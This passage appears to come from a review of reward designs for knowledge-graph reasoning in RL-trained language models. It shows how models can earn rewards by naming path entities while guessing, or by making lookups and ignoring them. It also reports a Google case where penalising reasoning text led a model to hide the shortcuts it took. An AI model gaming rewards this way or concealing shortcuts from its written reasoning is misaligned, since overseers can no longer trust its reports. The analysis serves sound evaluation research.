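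The cap of 0.8 keeps the answer more important than the path. *Repair Before Reinforce* adds the gate to Kansal and Jha's formula but keeps their numbers.

### One reward worked by hand

Suppose a question asks where Tom studied and offers four universities as possible answers. The reference path is the teacher path, in which Mary taught Tom and works at MIT. Its three entities are Tom, Mary and MIT.

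Suppose a model writes, "Tom, Mary and MIT come to mind, so I'll guess MIT." The trace names all three entities, so $c$ and $h$ are both 1. With no penalty for repetition, Kansal and Jha's path reward is 1.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.5, the maximum. The right answer adds 0.1, for a total of 1.6, the same as for a trace explaining that Mary taught Tom and works at MIT.

The table compares this guess with other outputs under the three formulas that count entities.

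| Output | Kansal and Jha | Neuroscience study | *Repair Before Reinforce* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound argument with all three entities | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Right guess, all three entities named | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Right answer, only Tom and MIT named | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Right answer, no entity named | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, all three entities named | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

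Without a gate, a wrong answer with full overlap receives a higher reward than a right answer with none. The gate corrects this and also reduces the average reward for guessing. A model that names all three entities and picks one of the four options at random would average 0.78 under Kansal and Jha's formula and −0.35 with the gate.

But a lucky guess passes the gate just as a sound argument does, and the gate filters out even fewer answers from memory, because those are often right. Before any training on the graph, the Qwen3 model already answered 78.1% of the neuroscience test questions correctly, and between 81% and 91% of those in *Repair Before Reinforce*. It must have used general knowledge or clues in the questions. If the training questions are similar, most of the model's answers will pass the gate whether or not it uses the path.

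The third row shows an unintended effect of the neuroscience study's cap. All of that study's reinforcement learning uses two-link paths, which have three entities, and naming two of them gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.83, which is above the cap. If the question names the source and one of the options names the answer, a model can earn the full path reward by repeating both, and mentioning Mary would add nothing. Many of the study's actual questions describe a case without naming the source, which makes this shortcut harder.

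### When the graph is available

Yan and colleagues set a stricter standard for a match. A triple counts only if the trace contains its source, relation and target, so a list of three names earns nothing. With $T$ the set of triples on the reference path, the reward is

$$R = F_1 + \alpha\,\frac{|\{t \in T : \text{all three parts of } t \text{ appear in the trace}\}|}{|T|},$$

where $F_1$ is the F1 of the model's answers. The three parts can appear anywhere in the trace, though, even in unrelated sentences. The model also has the triples in its input and could copy them. With no gate, it would get the path reward even after a wrong answer.

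The reference paths can themselves be spurious. When a dataset provides none, a search collects the paths from the question's entities to the known answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash discards those that don't fit the question. Mistakes in this filtering, an approach also used in RAPL and ReG, carry over into the reward.

Adding the path reward raised F1 on CWQ from 70.8 to 73.9. The paper also reports a gain from 77.3 to 81.3 on WebQSP, but this may compare two different models. Elsewhere, the paper gives 81.3 as its Llama model's score on WebQSP, while the 73.9 on CWQ nearly matches the score of its Qwen model, which scored 78.1 on WebQSP.

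Wang and Yu reward the act of consulting the graph. Their total is the sum of four parts:

$$R = \min(0.5\,n,\; 0.8) + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{reason}} + R_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of lookups. The format reward is 0.5 for using the required markers, including the one that starts a lookup. A language model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, and the answer reward is 1 or 0.

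Suppose the judge gives every trace 0.8 for its reasoning. A right answer without a lookup earns 1.8, while a wrong answer after two lookups earns 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.1. A model that can answer correctly from memory earns the most, 3.1, by making two lookups and ignoring the results. The cap limits how much the model can gain from unnecessary lookups but doesn't make it use the results.

The model can answer many of these questions from memory. The same Qwen model, before training and without a graph, got 47.0% of WebQSP questions right, compared with 83.2% for the finished system. Wang and Yu let the model fall back on memory when the graph lacks a fact, which is sensible but makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the graph or from memory.

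One of their example traces is also misleading. When asked for Utah's time zone, the model writes that it has no specific knowledge of it and then looks it up, though a large language model could almost certainly answer without the lookup. Training on such examples teaches a model to state that it lacks knowledge as part of the format, whether or not that is true.

### What the papers tested

All five papers take some precaution against empty traces or unnecessary lookups, but none tests whether the answer depends on the trace.

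Kansal and Jha require two matches for the bonus and penalise repetition. In their tests, changing the order of the wrong options lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.5%, and the model did no better on questions that shared triples with the training paths. These two results make it less likely that the model relies on the position of an option or on memorised chains. But a model that recalled the answer from pretraining and then wrote a path would pass both tests.

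The neuroscience study penalizes long outputs because a model might otherwise keep writing until it happened to mention the right concepts. The paper describes the gate in its text but not in its pseudocode, and reports no comparison with an ungated version. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 89.5%.

The paper presents one trace as closely following its reference path, which runs from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement. But the trace mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum, and it reaches the right answer mainly by eliminating the other options. The paper does not systematically check how well traces match their paths, leaving that to future work.

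*Repair Before Reinforce* cites the neuroscience study as evidence that gating makes training more stable, although that study didn't test this. Its own experiments test whether repairing gaps in the model's knowledge before reinforcement learning improves the results. After the model has learned single facts, a language model reviews its mistakes, removes faulty questions and generates extra practice on facts that the model still gets wrong. Reinforcement learning then added 1.3 to 3.3 points on longer paths, compared with 0.1 to 1.2 without this repair. Better knowledge of single facts could help a model combine them, but every version used the same gated reward, so the gain doesn't show whether the traces are genuine. Shuffling the options changed accuracy by less than a point on average.

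Yan and colleagues come closest to measuring the reasoning traces. The share of reference triples that the model found rose from 61.5% after imitation to 68.9% with the answer reward, and to 72.3% when the path reward was added. The answer reward therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The measure is also close to what the path reward rewards, as it was for the agents trained on path spuriousness. GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs somewhat more relevant when training included the path reward, but whether the model used the reasoning it wrote can't be determined from the text alone.

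Wang and Yu removed each part of their reward in turn. Removing the lookup reward changed accuracy by less than a point on all eight benchmarks, while removing the answer reward lowered it by 3 to 10 points. The lookup reward seems to matter little, perhaps because the model had already learned how to search through imitation.

### When training changes what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a case that shows why a trace's wording can be poor evidence. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

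The accident shows that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match. A path reward also acts on the written text, so if a model names more of the right entities during training, the rise in coverage doesn't show whether it is reasoning better or has learned what to write.

Google's result doesn't show that path rewards make models hide shortcuts. Penalizing a model for discussing a shortcut encourages it not to mention the shortcut. Formulas that count entities or triples don't create this incentive, because a model can admit to guessing and still earn the full reward, as in the trace about Tom. KG-Hopper is closer to Google's case because its judge scores the reasoning as a whole. A judge would probably give an admitted guess a low score, so the model could earn more by not admitting it.

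Naming the right path may also help the model answer. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so a relevant fact in the trace can influence the answer. The best evidence for this is Kansal and Jha's path-only version, which gained 8.4 points without any reward for the answer. This evidence is ambiguous because the path often ends at the right answer, and when it does, rewarding the model for naming the path's entities partly rewards it for naming the answer.

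A more direct test would be to edit the trace and let the model continue from there. In Tom's case, a tester could replace MIT with Stanford as Mary's employer, in a version that gives the model no other information about Tom. If the model still answers MIT, the sentence about Mary's job did not determine its answer. For Explore-on-Graph and KG-Hopper, the tester could instead change the fact in the graph, as in the earlier perturbation tests, and see whether the trace and the answer both change.
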